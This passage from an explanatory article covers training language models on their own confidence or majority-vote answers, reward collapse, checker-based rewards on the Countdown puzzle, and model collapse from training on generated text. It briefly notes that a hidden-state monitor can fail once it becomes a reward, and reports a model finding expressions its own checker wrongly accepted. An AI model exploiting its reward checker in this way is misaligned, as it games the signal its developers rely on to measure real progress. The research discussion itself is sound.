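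A threshold calibrated before training would no longer be reliable afterwards. Similarly, a reader of hidden states may stop being useful as a monitor if it becomes part of the reward.

### Small datasets and selected signals

Internal rewards can still be useful if training is limited to a small set of problems. He and colleagues trained the same model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. The model didn't collapse when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. They repeated the 32-problem and 512-problem runs from three random starting points each, and the outcome for each size was the same every time.

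They suggest that a model can memorize its answers to a few problems without changing much else. As evidence, they measured how far training moved the model's output probabilities from their original values. The distance was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits their explanation, but a twofold difference is rather small to explain why training on 32 problems never caused a collapse and training on 512 always did.

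This makes the method most promising for test-time training, in which a developer adapts a model to the questions it has to answer. Majority-vote training on 40 competition problems improved a model's accuracy on those problems and on another competition, without causing it to collapse.

Training a model on its most common answer can help even when that answer is wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the rewarded answers was correct, yet accuracy on two competitions had improved. In another test, they trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong. Each time, it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. The model had also learned to solve those two when trained on them directly, so they were probably unusually easy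 to improve.

These results make more sense if the early gains come largely from format and general habits of reasoning. A student who practises setting out calculations clearly may do better in an exam, even if every practice answer was wrong. The gains are limited because training a model on its own confidence can't supply a fact it lacks.

The starting model also matters. A small Qwen model that had already learned from examples of long reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout training, while the corresponding base model's fell almost to zero by step 200. Larger models weren't more stable, as Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter base model became unstable well before the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Accuracy usually declined, but Zhang and colleagues found that it was still rising in a Qwen model specialized in maths when their runs ended.

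More recent methods try to make the reward harder to earn. Lu and colleagues' method, called SIF, sorts each answer's tokens from most to least certain and averages their self-certainty in ten windows. One answer beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight windows. To earn a reward, an answer must beat at least three quarters of the other answers to the same question. If all the answers earn the same reward, the training program skips the question. Very short answers don't count.

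Training on competition maths with Qwen3-1.7B gave these accuracies on the training problems:

| Method | Middle of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitor | 68.6% | 24.6% |
| Vigor | 73.2% | 65.4% |
| SIF | 75.2% | 71.1% |

Vigor bases its reward on the size of a gradient, adjusted for the answer's length. It declined much less than Intuitor here, but even at its best stage, it reduced a Llama model's average accuracy across 12 tests from 24.7% to 21.6%. Using a gradient, which is harder to compute than a probability, did not prevent the decline in that model.

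SIF slowed the decline considerably but didn't stop it. The main runs lasted only 115 steps, whereas He and colleagues' most stable setting took about 1,000 to collapse, so the runs were too short to tell whether SIF prevents collapse or delays it. On both Qwen models, SIF also had a higher average across the 12 tests than training with an answer key, which is another sign that much of the benefit in short runs comes from something other than learning which answers are right. Joarder and others have proposed a different remedy that combines several internal rewards.

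### Rewards from a checker

He et al. expect more from *external* rewards, which come from unlabelled text or a procedure that checks answers. A proof checker can verify a proof in seconds even if finding it took years, and it doesn't become less strict as the model changes. Such checks still have limits, since a program can pass every test and be wrong on an input that nobody tested.

The experiment used a number puzzle called Countdown. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, for example, a player could write 3 × 7 + 5. Checking an expression is easier than finding one, because it takes only a little arithmetic and no searching. The researchers trained two Qwen base models on 4,000 puzzles and compared three rewards: low entropy, the correct verdict from a scoring program, and the model's own verdict when a prompt asked it to check the expression.

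Training on the model's own verdict worked much better than training on low entropy. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate because the model found expressions that its checker wrongly accepted. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the share of puzzles solved correctly kept rising. A chat-trained version of the smaller model began above 60% and reached more than 80%. It worked with either of two checking prompts, while the base version worked with only one.

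He and colleagues classify this as an external reward, but the same parameters produced both the expression and the verdict, so it isn't an outside check. The difference between finding an expression and checking it seems to have helped. A model that can't find 3 × 7 + 5 may still be able to work out that it equals 26, so its errors in checking needn't match its errors in searching. That advantage would shrink on tasks where checking requires the same knowledge as answering, as with the drug wrongly believed to be safe for children. In Countdown, the scoring program provided the outside check, and developers can use a similar program wherever a calculation can show whether an answer is correct.

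### Training on one's own text

Model collapse, in the sense of decay from training on generated text, can happen without a reward. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in language models, which lost rare content first.

A rare fact can disappear quickly when each model trains on text written by its predecessor. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and each new model trains on 1,000 documents generated by the previous one. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly, there is a 37% chance that the first set of generated documents won't mention the fact. The chance that it has disappeared by the tenth generation is about 84%. Once the fact is gone, later models can't recover it from the generated text.

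Later work found that the result depends on whether the original data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original text and added each generation's output to it. Models trained this way avoided the steady decline that occurred when generated text replaced the original. In the simplified mathematical case the researchers analysed, the error stayed below a fixed limit regardless of the number of generations.
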